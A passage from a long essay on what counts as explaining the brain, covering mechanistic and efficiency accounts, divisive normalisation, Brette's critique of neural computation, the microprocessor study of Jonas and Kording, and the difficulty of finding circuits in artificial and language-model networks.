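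A description of a mechanism can also be wrong about the brain. Craver distinguishes "how-possibly" models, which describe parts and activities that could produce a phenomenon, from "how-actually" models, which describe the ones that do. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (Weiskopf, 2011) gives computer simulations of vision as an example of how-possibly models. Such a program compares and joins symbols, but its programmer need not believe that the human visual system contains those symbols or carries out those operations. We need evidence about the brain, not just the model itself, to tell where a model falls between the two kinds. Craver also warns that words such as "process", "encode" and "represent" can make an explanation look complete when nobody knows what happens at that step.

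### The mapping requirement

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) turned this view into a test for mathematical models. Under this test, a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its variables plausibly correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies among those variables plausibly correspond to causal relations among the parts.

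One of their test cases is a model of finger movements that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985. If people wag both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up, at some point the fingers switch involuntarily to moving as mirror images. The model has one variable, φ, which is how far apart the two fingers are in their cycles. It is 0 for mirror-image movement and π, or half a cycle, for parallel movement. The equation is:

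dφ/dt = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ

*a* and *b* are adjustable numbers, and *b*/*a* falls as the fingers speed up. While *b*/*a* is above 1/4, both patterns are stable, so after a small disturbance the fingers return to the pattern they were in. Below 1/4, only the mirror-image pattern is stable. The model therefore predicts that people will switch to it suddenly as they speed up, and will not automatically switch back when they slow down.

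But φ describes a relation between two fingers, and *a* and *b* do not stand for any muscle, nerve or brain region. Kaplan and Craver think the equation accurately describes something that still needs explaining. Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein had argued in 2008 that such models do explain, because they predict new results and unify old ones. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, also disputes the claim that every explanation in neuroscience is mechanistic. That claim would rule out many explanations in cognitive science, which, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, often set out the tasks that lead from a stimulus to a response without showing how parts of the brain carry them out.

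If the mapping requirement is right, a model that copies a brain function may explain nothing about how the brain performs it, just as the phone app that totals prices doesn't show how a cash register works inside. A model can also meet the requirement without being a simulation, as the account of the knee-jerk reflex does by identifying real parts and real causal relations. But Bechtel and Abrahamsen argued in 2010, using the body's daily clock as their example, that when the parts of a mechanism feed back on one another, researchers need equations and simulations to find out whether the proposed parts would keep oscillating.

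David Kaplan also held that, other things being equal, a more accurate and detailed model explains better. Taken literally, this means that the best model of the brain would leave nothing out. Many modellers disagree, and so do some philosophers who accept the rest of the mechanistic account. Arnon Levy and Bechtel argue that leaving out detail can improve an explanation by showing which features of a mechanism matter. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, whose explanatory status philosophers dispute, are attractive partly because they apply to many kinds of neuron in many species.

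### Divisive normalisation

The most discussed challenge to the mapping requirement comes from the visual system. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that some neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to receive signals from the eyes, respond strongly to a bar at one particular angle. They suggested that such a neuron simply adds up inputs from points along a line. Researchers later found that a cell that prefers a vertical bar responds less to it when a horizontal bar crosses it. Hubel and Wiesel's account could not explain this, because it implies that the added bar should not reduce the cell's input.

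In 1992, David Heeger proposed that the cortex divides each cell's response by the activity of the local population:

*R*ᵢ = *E*ᵢ / (σ² + Σ*E*)

*R*ᵢ is the response of one cell, and *E*ᵢ is how strongly the stimulus drives it. Σ*E* is the total drive to the cell and all those nearby, and σ² is a constant that determines how strong the drive must be before the response levels off.

Suppose there are only two cells, one preferring vertical bars and the other horizontal bars, and σ² is 10. A vertical bar drives the vertical cell at 40 and the horizontal cell at 0, so the vertical cell responds at 40/(10 + 40) = 0.8. When the experimenter adds a horizontal bar, the horizontal cell's drive also rises to 40. The vertical cell's response falls to 40/(10 + 40 + 40), or about 0.44, although its own drive has not changed.

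The formula fitted many puzzling recordings, but it barely hints at a mechanism. The sum roughly represents inhibition from neighbouring cells, without specifying how they exert it. In 1994, Matteo Carandini and Heeger proposed that the neighbours make the cell's membrane leakier, so that the same input changes its voltage less. But drugs that block this kind of inhibition turned out not to abolish the effect.

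The model gained ground after this. Researchers fitted the same formula to the retina, the auditory cortex, visual attention and the sense of smell in invertebrates, and found evidence that different circuits divide by different physical means. By 2012, Carandini and Heeger were calling normalisation a "canonical neural computation", an operation that brains use repeatedly in different places. They thought these systems probably shared the computation and not the mechanism.

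### Explaining why a circuit would divide

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2014 that this kind of work explains something even though it doesn't meet the mapping requirement. A detailed model of one circuit can show how that circuit performs division, but not why so many circuits with different mechanisms do the same thing. Adding more detail makes their common feature harder to see. Chirimuuta thinks the explanation is what division is useful for.

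One benefit is that division preserves a cell's preferences when the stimulus gets stronger. Suppose a tilted bar drives the vertical cell at 40 and the horizontal cell at 20. If σ² is still 10, they respond at about 0.57 and 0.29, a ratio of two to one. A brighter bar that drives both cells ten times as hard produces responses of about 0.66 and 0.33, still two to one. If each cell levelled off separately, with only its own drive added to σ² in the denominator, the brighter bar would produce responses of 0.98 and 0.95, and it would be hard to tell the bar's angle from two responses so close together.

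Division can also reduce repetition. Neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to look alike, so neurons that each respond to their own small patch largely duplicate one another's signals. JPEG compression makes photo files smaller by exploiting this similarity, and Horace Barlow suggested in 1961 that early stages of vision reduce repetition in a similar way. In 2001, simulations by Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli showed that normalisation makes the responses of neurons in the early visual and auditory systems more independent of one another.

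Chirimuuta defends these efficiency explanations by a standard that mechanists also accept, that an explanation should show what would have happened if things had been different. If natural images had other regularities, or if the animal needed other information from them, a different way of combining signals would be efficient. She compares mechanistic and efficiency explanations to the two kinds that biologists give for an animal's traits. The chemistry of fur explains how a hare turns white in winter, and camouflage explains why hares that do so have survived.

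In *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation*, Kaplan argues that the existence of canonical computations does not establish a separate kind of explanation. Wajnerman Paz (2017) takes a middle position, arguing that the computations do call for more than one kind of explanation but are compatible with some of the mechanists' general claims. In *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, Brun and colleagues compare several accounts of this sort and find that many, but not all, can meet the same criteria as causal explanations.

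Chirimuuta seems right that "why would a circuit do this?" is a real question that more detail about membranes won't answer. But her examples are weaker evidence about why the cat's cortex in particular divides. Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen uses for normalisation, including sharpening cells' preferences and picking out the strongest of several signals. Division might be useful for all of these even if no particular one of them is the reason the cortex does it. Chirimuuta does not claim that real circuits are optimal, and she leaves it to other work to establish how evolution, development or experience made them efficient. Until somebody does that work, we can learn from an efficiency explanation why a circuit would benefit from dividing, but not whether it divides for that reason.

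### Prediction against understanding

In a later paper, *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2018) argues that neuroscientists who replace traditional models with artificial intelligence gain accuracy at the expense of understanding. A network with a million connection strengths might predict a cell's responses to photographs better than Heeger's formula, but only the formula lets someone see at a glance why adding a second bar weakens the response. She thinks the trade-off makes most sense if understanding does not require a theory to be strictly true. A formula that is wrong in its details may be easier to think with than an accurate replacement.

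The philosopher Henk de Regt gives the fullest account of what thinking with a theory involves. On his view, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is consistent, agrees with the evidence and is intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible to people who have the skills to use it, and one sign of those skills is recognising the theory's typical consequences without exact calculation. For example, anyone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. Intelligibility therefore depends partly on who is using the theory, and a physiologist may be unable to use an equation that a physicist finds obvious.

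De Regt and the mechanists would disagree about some models. A simulation that accurately included every neuron and synapse in a brain would meet the mechanists' mapping requirement as fully as any model could. But it would fail de Regt's test if nobody could foresee anything about its behaviour without running it. Lichtman makes a similar objection, that engineers who copied a brain would not understand their copy.

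A system with so many parts may still be intelligible. Coward (2024), in *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*, points out that the largest computing systems can have around 10¹⁵ transistors, about as many as the brain has synapses, and that no designer imagines them all at once. Engineers use several levels of description, from rough to exact, and can translate between them because the same two kinds of process, instructions and the reading or writing of data, occur at every level. Coward believes that brains also have two basic kinds of process, detecting conditions and recommending behaviours, because natural selection favours brains that economise on neurons and can learn new things without losing old ones. However, engineers designed their levels, and neuroscientists would have to discover whether a brain's levels translate so neatly.

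### Whether the brain computes at all

Asking whether a model reproduces the brain's computations assumes that the brain computes. Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist at the Institut de la Vision in Paris, thinks that neuroscientists make this assumption too easily.

When a neuron's firing varies with a stimulus, neuroscientists commonly say that the neuron encodes the stimulus and that other parts of the brain decode it. In *Neural coding*, Brette (2019) objects that only the experimenter can compare the firing with the stimulus, because the brain has access only to its own activity. If some part of the brain reads the code, researchers must still explain how that part understands what it reads. Cells in the heart also fire faster when a person runs, yet few people would call this a code for running speed. *Commentary on Brette*, a proposal by Jessica Thompson and Corey Maley, quotes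 Brette's conclusion that the coding metaphor is "disconnected from the causal structure of the brain".

Brette (2022) extends the criticism to algorithms in *Brains as Computers*. An algorithm is a finite series of elementary operations. The planets follow laws, and a program can calculate their orbits step by step, but the planets do not carry out those steps. Likewise, a successful simulation of a neuron does not show that the neuron runs an algorithm.

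Brette's 2026 book *The Brain, In Theory* argues that computation, information and other ideas from engineering suit living things badly. A published extract, *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, considers the well-known result that networks of simple model neurons can carry out any logical function. They can do so only if someone sets the connection strengths. Modellers treat these strengths as fixed settings and the neurons' activity as what changes, but in a brain both change through biological processes, without a programmer. A heap of transistors could also carry out any function if someone wired it up suitably, but nobody calls the heap a computer. Brette's summary of the book, *The brain, in theory*, proposes seeing the brain as a community of living cells that develops and organises itself.

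Some defenders think the dispute is about words. Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap define a computer as any physical machinery that can in principle compute every computable function, so they count the brain as one. Brette's heap of transistors is a fair objection to this. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, has a better reply because he offers a test that the brain could fail. He says a physical system computes when a mechanism manipulates representations and responds only to the properties that represent something. In a digital computer, changing a voltage can be part of a computation, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer cannot. Computation doesn't require a program, since people computed for centuries with slide rules, which represent numbers by lengths.

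Maley gives the example of a moth pursued by bats. The louder the bat's calls, the faster certain neurons in the moth's ear fire. At low firing rates the moth turns away from the sound, and at high rates it moves erratically or folds its wings and drops. Maley holds that the firing rate represents how near the bat is, and that the moth's nervous system performs a computation, probably an analogue one, when it uses this rate to select a manoeuvre. Brette could still ask why the rate counts as a representation rather than just one cause in a chain. Maley's test does not settle this disagreement because it relies on the concept of representation, and he admits that neuroscientists need a more precise account of that concept.

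Other defenders start from the task an animal has to perform. To fly to a food source due east, at 90 degrees on the compass, when the sun is at 120 degrees, an animal has to head 30 degrees to the left of the sun. Randy Gallistel concludes that its brain must represent the two angles and subtract one from the other. Brette replies that this is how an observer would solve the problem, and that the animal may do it differently. His objection is a good reason to test a computational model against the brain, but not to avoid proposing one. Brette accepts that talk of coding can be legitimate when the problem really is one of communication, as when the optic nerve has to carry signals from the whole retina through relatively few fibres, which is where Barlow's idea of saving on signals applies best.

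Brette's criticism is therefore less of a problem for modelling than it seems. If he is right, researchers should stop assuming that the brain has an algorithm to copy, but they could still write down the laws by which its cells interact and simulate what follows from them.

### A proposal to combine the criteria

*Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (Memming Park, Gonzalo de Polavieja and colleagues, 2026) proposes models that would meet several of these demands together. The first of its four criteria is that a model must be understandable. Researchers could map the model's components onto biological parts or onto computations, or use abstractions that people find easy to think with, so the proposal allows both Craver's kind of explanation and Chirimuuta's.

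The second criterion gives the proposal its name. A neurocybernetic model treats the brain as a controller that acts on the world through a body and senses the results. The model must do more than predict recordings. When researchers connect it to a simulated body and surroundings, it must produce meaningful behaviour, using components that correspond to biological ones such as brain regions and cell types. The remaining criteria are that the model should represent differences between situations, individuals and species instead of averaging over them, and that researchers should be able to fit it to very large and varied datasets.

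If Chirimuuta is right about the trade-off, the first and last criteria will conflict, because a model large enough to fit everything may be too complicated for anyone to reason with. Park and colleagues suggest using opaque networks, which are easier to train on a large scale, to guide the training of more interpretable models. This could help researchers find a good interpretable model, but a model simple enough to reason with may still predict poorly. Brette would probably object to the second criterion, because he thinks neuroscience has borrowed engineering ideas such as control too freely. The proposal is still a research programme, and its success depends on whether anyone can build such a model for a whole animal.

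### What the accounts imply for the three claims

Few of these writers address the three claims in so many words, but their positions imply answers.

| Account | Are descriptive maps insufficient? | Is a running model necessary? | Is reproducing the function sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic explanation | Yes, because they leave out what the parts do to one another | No, except to check mechanisms too complicated to follow unaided | No, the model's parts must correspond to real ones |
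| Efficiency explanation | Yes, because they do not show why a circuit works as it does | No, an equation and an argument can be enough | No, a copy may not reveal what the function is good for |
| De Regt's account of understanding | Yes, unless someone has a theory to apply to them | No, if people can see the theory's consequences without one | No, people must be able to reason with the model |
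| Brette's objection | Yes, because an explanation must describe how processes are organised | Not one that runs the brain's supposed algorithm | No, the brain may work quite differently |
| Neurocybernetic modelling | Yes, anatomy is only one of several constraints | Yes, for explaining the behaviour of a whole animal | No, the model must also be understandable and have biologically identifiable parts |

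All five imply that neither mapping the brain nor reproducing a function is enough for an explanation, but they disagree about whether a running model is necessary.

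## Neuroscience methods tried on machines whose workings are known

Neuroscientists usually cannot check the results of a method they apply to a brain, because nobody knows how the brain does what they are studying. To test a method, they need a system with a ground truth, meaning a known correct account of how it works. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes a circular problem in which researchers need the data to tell whether their analyses are useful, but need to test the analyses to tell whether the data will be useful. He and Kording tried to solve this problem by studying an old computer chip as though it were an animal.

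### The chip and its adder

The MOS 6502 microprocessor, released in 1975, ran the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari video game console. A group called Visual6502 removed the casings of several of these chips, photographed the silicon, and traced 3,510 transistors, which are electrically controlled switches, and the wires between them. They inferred another 1,018 transistors that the photographs did not show. The result is a connectome of the chip, and a simulator based on it computes the state of every transistor from moment to moment. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to run ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour. The games ran without a player because the simulator was too slow and had no joystick.

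Students of electrical engineering learn how such a chip works in layers. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that will carry it out. If the instruction is to add, two numbers go from the registers, which are small stores of eight binary digits each, to an arithmetic unit that contains an adder. The adder works much as a child does on paper, column by column. In each column it takes a digit from each number, *a* and *b*, and a digit *c* carried from the column to the right. It produces a digit of the sum and a new carry:

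sum = *a* XOR *b* XOR *c*

carry = (*a* AND *b*) OR (*c* AND (*a* XOR *b*))

An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, an AND gate when both are, and an OR gate when at least one is. To add 3 and 1 (011 and 001 in binary), the adder starts with the right-hand column, which has two 1s, so it writes 0 and carries 1. The middle column has a 1, a 0 and the carried 1, so the adder again writes 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column has only the carried 1, so the adder writes 1, and the answer is 100, which is 4. Each gate can be built from a few transistors.

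Jonas and Kording hoped the methods would lead to this sort of account. It describes what a group of transistors computes, by what steps and in which parts, with little mention of individual transistors.

### Wiring and lesions

The two researchers had already analyzed the chip's wiring in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014). A program sorted the transistors around three registers into types by their positions and connections, as anatomists sort neurons. One type turned out to hold a digit from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. Two others mostly served as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controlled whether the registers took digits from a shared set of wires or put digits onto it.

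In 2014 they presented this as a success, since a computer architect would recognise the types. In 2017 they called it "superficially impressive". All the transistors they had mapped are physically alike, so the program had sorted them by a mixture of nearby and distant wiring, and its output did not show how the processor works. The second verdict seems a little harsh, because sorting identical transistors by their roles is a step towards understanding the circuit. But the program produced only the groups, and the researchers could name them "clocked" or "inverter" because they had the original schematics, which no one has for a brain.

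For the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording damaged every transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and then checked whether each game got far enough to draw its first picture. Damage to any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 had no effect. (The figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The transistors that only Donkey Kong needs to start belong to adders and other general-purpose circuits, and none is there for any particular game. Presumably the start of Donkey Kong happens to need an operation, or a combination of digits, that the other two games do not. A researcher who did not know the chip might announce the discovery of Donkey Kong transistors, much as Lazebnik's biologists named a Most Important Component in their radio.

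The 1,565 harmless lesions could mislead a researcher just as badly. Coward points out that in a computing system a single wrong connection will cause a fault in some feature. Many of the lesioned transistors therefore probably matter for something the chip did not have to do while starting three games. The lesions also forced each transistor on, and forcing it off instead might have produced a different list of harmless lesions.

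### Recordings

Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's change from off to on as a spike, to imitate recordings from neurons. They plotted how often each transistor spiked against the brightness of the pixel that the console had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single peak, like a neuron in the visual cortex that prefers bars at one angle. Yet none of the five examples they show is directly related to the pixel's brightness. Both the activity of these transistors and the brightness of the screen probably varied with the stage of the game.

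Next they looked for transistors that spiked together. In a sample of 64, most pairs showed almost no correlation, which suggests that the transistors act independently. Yet a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how many would spike at once. The two findings are compatible because 64 transistors form 2,016 pairs, and weak correlations across many pairs add up. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.05, the number spiking together would have about four times the variance expected under independence. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong correlations across groups of neurons, and often assume they can learn something from it about how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

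They also averaged the switching within several regions of the chip, much as a brain scanner averages over many neurons. The averages looked like brain signals. Each region had its own rhythms, and the fluctuations were weaker at higher frequencies, roughly following a power law. Some neuroscientists take such a power law as a sign that the brain keeps itself poised between order and disorder. In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation, and it would make little sense to call a processor poised in this way. According to Coward, such averages miss so much because they treat transistors as interchangeable, whereas the features of a computer depend on each transistor's particular connections. Engineers do treat transistors as alike when they calculate heat flow or electrical noise. Similarly, models that treat the neurons in a group as identical have reproduced seizures and the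 effects of anaesthesia but, according to Coward, no specific cognitive process.

Neuroscientists often use a test called Granger causality to work out which regions influence which. It compares two ways of predicting a signal *Y*:

*Y*(*t*) = Σ *a*ᵢ *Y*(*t* − *i*) + error

*Y*(*t*) = Σ *a*ᵢ *Y*(*t* − *i*) + Σ *b*ᵢ *X*(*t* − *i*) + error

Granger causality compares two predictions of a signal, *Y*. One uses only the past of *Y*, and the other adds the past of another signal, *X*. If adding *X* improves the prediction, *X* "Granger-causes" *Y*. Jonas and Kording applied the test to their regional averages. It correctly showed the registers influencing the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic, and the instruction decoder influencing a set of status bits. But during Donkey Kong it also showed communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and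 during Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Without already knowing how the chip works, nobody could have told the correct links from the false one.

The last analysis in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" used the activity of all 3,510 transistors at once. The recording is a table with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment. Dimensionality reduction approximates this table with a few patterns of activity that rise and fall over time. The analysis used a version that forbids negative numbers, with six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable result. It then compared the patterns with 25 signals known to exist inside the chip. One pattern followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

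These matches are real, and finding similar ones in a brain might have made a good paper. But they reveal very little about how the chip processes information, because a machine with a clock and a memory could be doing almost anything. Jonas and Kording could also compare the patterns with signals whose purpose they already knew, whereas a neuroscientist has to guess which variables to use.

### A perfect copy without an explanation

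Jonas and Kording had a perfect simulation of the chip from the start. It was built from the wiring map, which was possible because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. With that rule and the connections, a computer can work out everything the chip will do. Neurons vary far more than transistors, and nobody has the corresponding rule for each of them.

The study is therefore evidence against two of the three claims about maps and models. A complete wiring map, complete recordings and thousands of lesions were not enough to understand the chip. A running model that reproduced the chip's function was not enough either. The simulator could predict the voltage on every wire and, apart from its speed, could have replaced the chip. By the tests of prediction, replacement and building a copy, anyone who had the simulator understood the chip perfectly. Yet a person with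 only the simulator and these methods would not have learned that the chip contains an adder.

A defender of the third claim could fairly reply that they meant a model somebody designs from an idea of how the task gets done, not a copy traced from photographs. But anyone who gives this reply concedes that the idea provides the explanation and the running program only tests it. We can learn less from the study about whether a running model is necessary, because the equations for one column of an adder fit on two lines and a reader can follow them without a computer.

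Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, try to define understanding so that a stored simulation does not count. Under their definition, an investigator has reverse engineered a system only after producing a short program that takes a description of a desired behaviour and returns the smallest set of changes to the system that would produce it. The program has to be too short to contain a simulation of the whole system, and the requirement that changes be minimal stops the investigator from simply replacing the system with a new one. For instance, someone who understands a binary adder can make it subtract by flipping every digit of the second number and starting with a carry of 1, whereas someone who has only a simulation would have to search for that method.

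Gurushankar and Grover prove that no program can solve this problem for every system. Their proof uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can determine whether any given program's behaviour has a given property. They also work through small systems for which the problem can be solved, including a toy network based on the brain's reward circuit. Their result rules out a universal method for reverse engineering, but it does not show that any particular brain circuit is impossible to understand.

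### Whether the test was fair

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas recalls presenting the work at a workshop at MIT. Some in the audience said they had had the same idea ten years earlier, and others said he was attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the paper expressed something most thoughtful people in the field believed but had not said aloud.

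Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in how they respond to the same situation, they have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and their connections change whenever they learn. A processor runs any program on the same hardware, whereas in a brain, he said, "the software is the hardware". Jonas and Kording accept that such differences are a reason for caution, and add that a typical neuron has thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor. But they think the chip should have been the easier subject, since it is small, behaves identically every time and allows any experiment.

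Some of the differences Sejnowski raises do little to defend the methods. Spare circuits make a lesion harder to interpret, because damage to a part that normally performs a function may have no visible effect. Variability adds noise to every recording. His point about software is better, since the chip, like the computer in Brown's tale, uses the same hardware for everything. A machine with some parts devoted to particular tasks would have been a fairer test of the lesion method. The researchers acknowledge that damaging the entire graphics chip might have roughly separated functions, though they would not call that understanding.

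Another objection is that three games are a narrow set of behaviours, and the recordings covered little more than the games starting up. Jonas and Kording agree that this limited what dimensionality reduction could find. They used only games because neuroscientists cannot yet run custom programs on an animal. The first of their three remedies is to isolate one computation. If the processor had carried out the same sum at every step, lesions that disrupted the sum would have helped to identify the adder and the parts that support it.

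Jonas and Kording's second remedy is better theory. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University objected in Communications of the ACM that one group's failure does not show that a whole field would fail after decades of developing specialised tools and theories. But he agreed with their main point, and compared neuroscientists to the astronomers who had catalogued the motions of the planets before Kepler found laws that described them and Newton explained the laws. Jonas and Kording describe their study as a check on the "naïve use" of the methods, so Lewicki's objection mainly limits what others may conclude from it. The study shows that these analyses do not produce an explanation by themselves, but leaves open what researchers with a good theory would achieve with the same data.

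The call for theory does not supply one either. Jonas and Kording note that the number of possible models of the brain is enormous. If the brain is simple, somebody may guess the right model and confirm it by experiment, but if it is not, guessing and testing may never produce an answer. As a third remedy, they suggest searching the data explicitly for a hierarchy of parts within parts, or combining data from several different processors.

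The most specific criticism of the microprocessor study is that it left out stimulation. Benster notes in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that neuroscientists can now stimulate small groups of neurons and watch what happens elsewhere. On the chip, an experimenter would start with one transistor and soon learn how it works by setting the voltages on two of its terminals and measuring the third. The same procedure would reveal AND, OR and XOR in a handful of transistors, and an adder in a larger group. The wiring map would then show how the groups fit together.

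This plan would probably work better than anything in the original study. One column of an adder has three inputs, so eight trials would show everything it does. The whole eight-digit adder has 17 inputs, counting the initial carry, and needs 131,072 trials, which is still manageable on a simulator. A group of neurons with a hundred on-or-off inputs would need about 10³⁰ trials, so the experimenter would have to find a pattern from a tiny sample. The plan also depends on knowing where one module ends and the next begins. Benster acknowledges that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it can be divided this way.

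### Artificial neural networks as test machines

Jonas and Kording also mentioned artificial neural networks, which scientists were trying to reverse engineer. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that these networks are a better test of neuroscience methods than a chip. Their units add up weighted inputs from many others, roughly as neurons do, and the networks learn their tasks. An experimenter can record every unit, cut any connection and run the network again. If a result makes no sense, the cause can't be an unrecorded region or an unknown chemical.

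Nobody designed the procedure that a trained network learned, so researchers have no engineer's account to check their conclusions against. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because people who know the answer may unknowingly steer a method towards it, and they tend to test methods on systems that work in ways they already expect. She proposes that researchers instead use a method to form a hypothesis about how the network works, predict from it what a new manipulation will do, and then carry out the manipulation. But a wrong hypothesis about the network can pass several such tests, whereas researchers could have caught a wrong hypothesis about the chip at once by checking its schematics.

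Tests of this kind have cast doubt on some widely used methods. Neuroscientists have long assumed that sharply tuned neurons are important for what a region does. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks in which the tuning of single units mattered much less than this assumption implies, and strong tuning sometimes went with worse performance. Another study examined a common way of comparing two neural systems, which checks whether stimuli that evoke similar activity in one also do so in the other. The results were sensitive to features of the networks unrelated to their function. Analysing how activity changed over time gave more consistent insight into the computation.

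The largest effort of this kind now concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, by Anthropic, an AI company that builds such models, compares the problem of understanding them with the one neuroscientists face. In a technical paper, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the single neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express the activity of many neurons as a combination of a few "features" from a much longer list.

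Later work has partly restored the case for analysing single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in one of the main kinds of layer describe a model's computation as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. They used these neurons to trace which parts of the model cause particular behaviours.

If this result holds for other models, the neuroscientist's habit of studying cells one by one looks more reasonable than it did in 2023. But a list of neurons and their functions is still a descriptive map. Knowing that a transistor belongs to the carry circuit is much more useful to someone who already knows what an adder is. Other parts of a language model may also need different methods. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam of Goodfire, a company that studies how such networks work internally,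 considers the kind of layer that Arora and colleagues studied fairly tractable already. But he predicts that no single tool will work for a whole model, and expects researchers to need a different one for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words of a text to one another.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Researchers who study artificial networks often look for a circuit in a narrow sense, a subset of the components that reproduces some behaviour when they hold all the others at fixed values. The usual procedure is to remove one component at a time and keep only those that make a difference. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network to show how this can go wrong. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six parts:

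- *v*₁ = *x*₂
- *v*₂ and *v*₃ = *x*₁
- *v*₄ and *v*₅ = *x*₁ XOR *x*₂
- *v*₆ = 0

The network combines all six by XOR. The XOR of a value with itself is 0, so the two copies of *x*₁ cancel out, as do *v*₄ and *v*₅, and the output is always *x*₂.

Removing parts of a network one at a time can miss the circuits that compute its output. Suppose a researcher has narrowed the network down to *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃, which together reproduce the output, and removing any one of them spoils it. If the researcher removes *v*₂ and *v*₃ together, *v*₁ still produces the right output alone. *v*₂ and *v*₄ would also produce it without *v*₁, so the network contains two circuits that compute the same thing and share no parts.

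*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) looks for similar ambiguity in small networks trained to act as logic gates. It counts the circuits in each network that reproduce the gate perfectly, and then the valid interpretations of each circuit. The number of potential interpretations grows exponentially with circuit size.

Removing parts in combination would expose such cases, but there are too many combinations to test. The 6502's mapped transistors form about 6.2 million pairs and more than 10¹⁰⁵⁶ possible subsets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a more efficient method could avoid this search. They studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network that also forms part of language models, and assumed that the investigator has full access to the network's internals.

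They found that there is probably no efficient general method for answering many of the questions researchers most want to answer. One such question is whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that gives the right output for one particular input. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but no known method can find one in every case without the time needed growing extremely fast as the network grows. Finding a circuit that works on all possible inputs is harder still. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or an approximately smallest circuit is acceptable. It is similarly hard to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, which is the general form of the lesion method. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had proved a comparable result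 about understanding the circuits of cognitive systems, even with many of the practical obstacles removed.

Researchers can answer some questions quickly, such as which neurons respond to examples of a concept and not to other things. But this is close to what a tuning curve measures, and the chip's brightness-tuned transistors show how little such a finding may reveal. Researchers can also quickly find a circuit that works on a given input and includes at least one neuron it can't do without, though it may also contain any number of useless neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular automatic methods mostly find circuits of this sort, which would explain why the circuits look right on the inputs researchers tried but fail on others.

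Hadad and colleagues measured how often that happens in small networks that classify images. They found circuits the standard way, by checking them against sample images, and then tested whether each circuit would still agree with the full network if the images changed very slightly. Only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the circuits passed, depending on the set of images. When the researchers instead used software that proves agreement over the whole range of small changes, all the resulting circuits passed and were only slightly larger. But for one set of images, finding a circuit took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second, and such software cannot yet handle the largest networks. Other researchers are trying to make the search faster without guaranteeing agreement, as in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026).

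The complexity results concern the worst case, and real networks may be easier to interpret. Computer scientists solve many large NP-complete problems in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues say that their findings should not discourage attempts to interpret networks. A trained network might have an internal structure that makes its circuits easy to find, though Adolfi and colleagues thought in 2025 that the evidence was against this. The compact descriptions that Arora and colleagues found may reflect such a structure, but tracing one circuit for a behaviour does not show that it is the smallest or the only one.

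Checking a guess about what a circuit computes is easier than finding the circuit without one, which also supports the call for better theory. Someone who suspects that a particular group of parts forms an adder can set the inputs, run the circuit and see whether it outputs the sum. This does not prove that the circuit will work on every input, but it takes far less work than searching thousands of parts for a circuit without knowing what it might compute.

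## What damage to the brain shows about function

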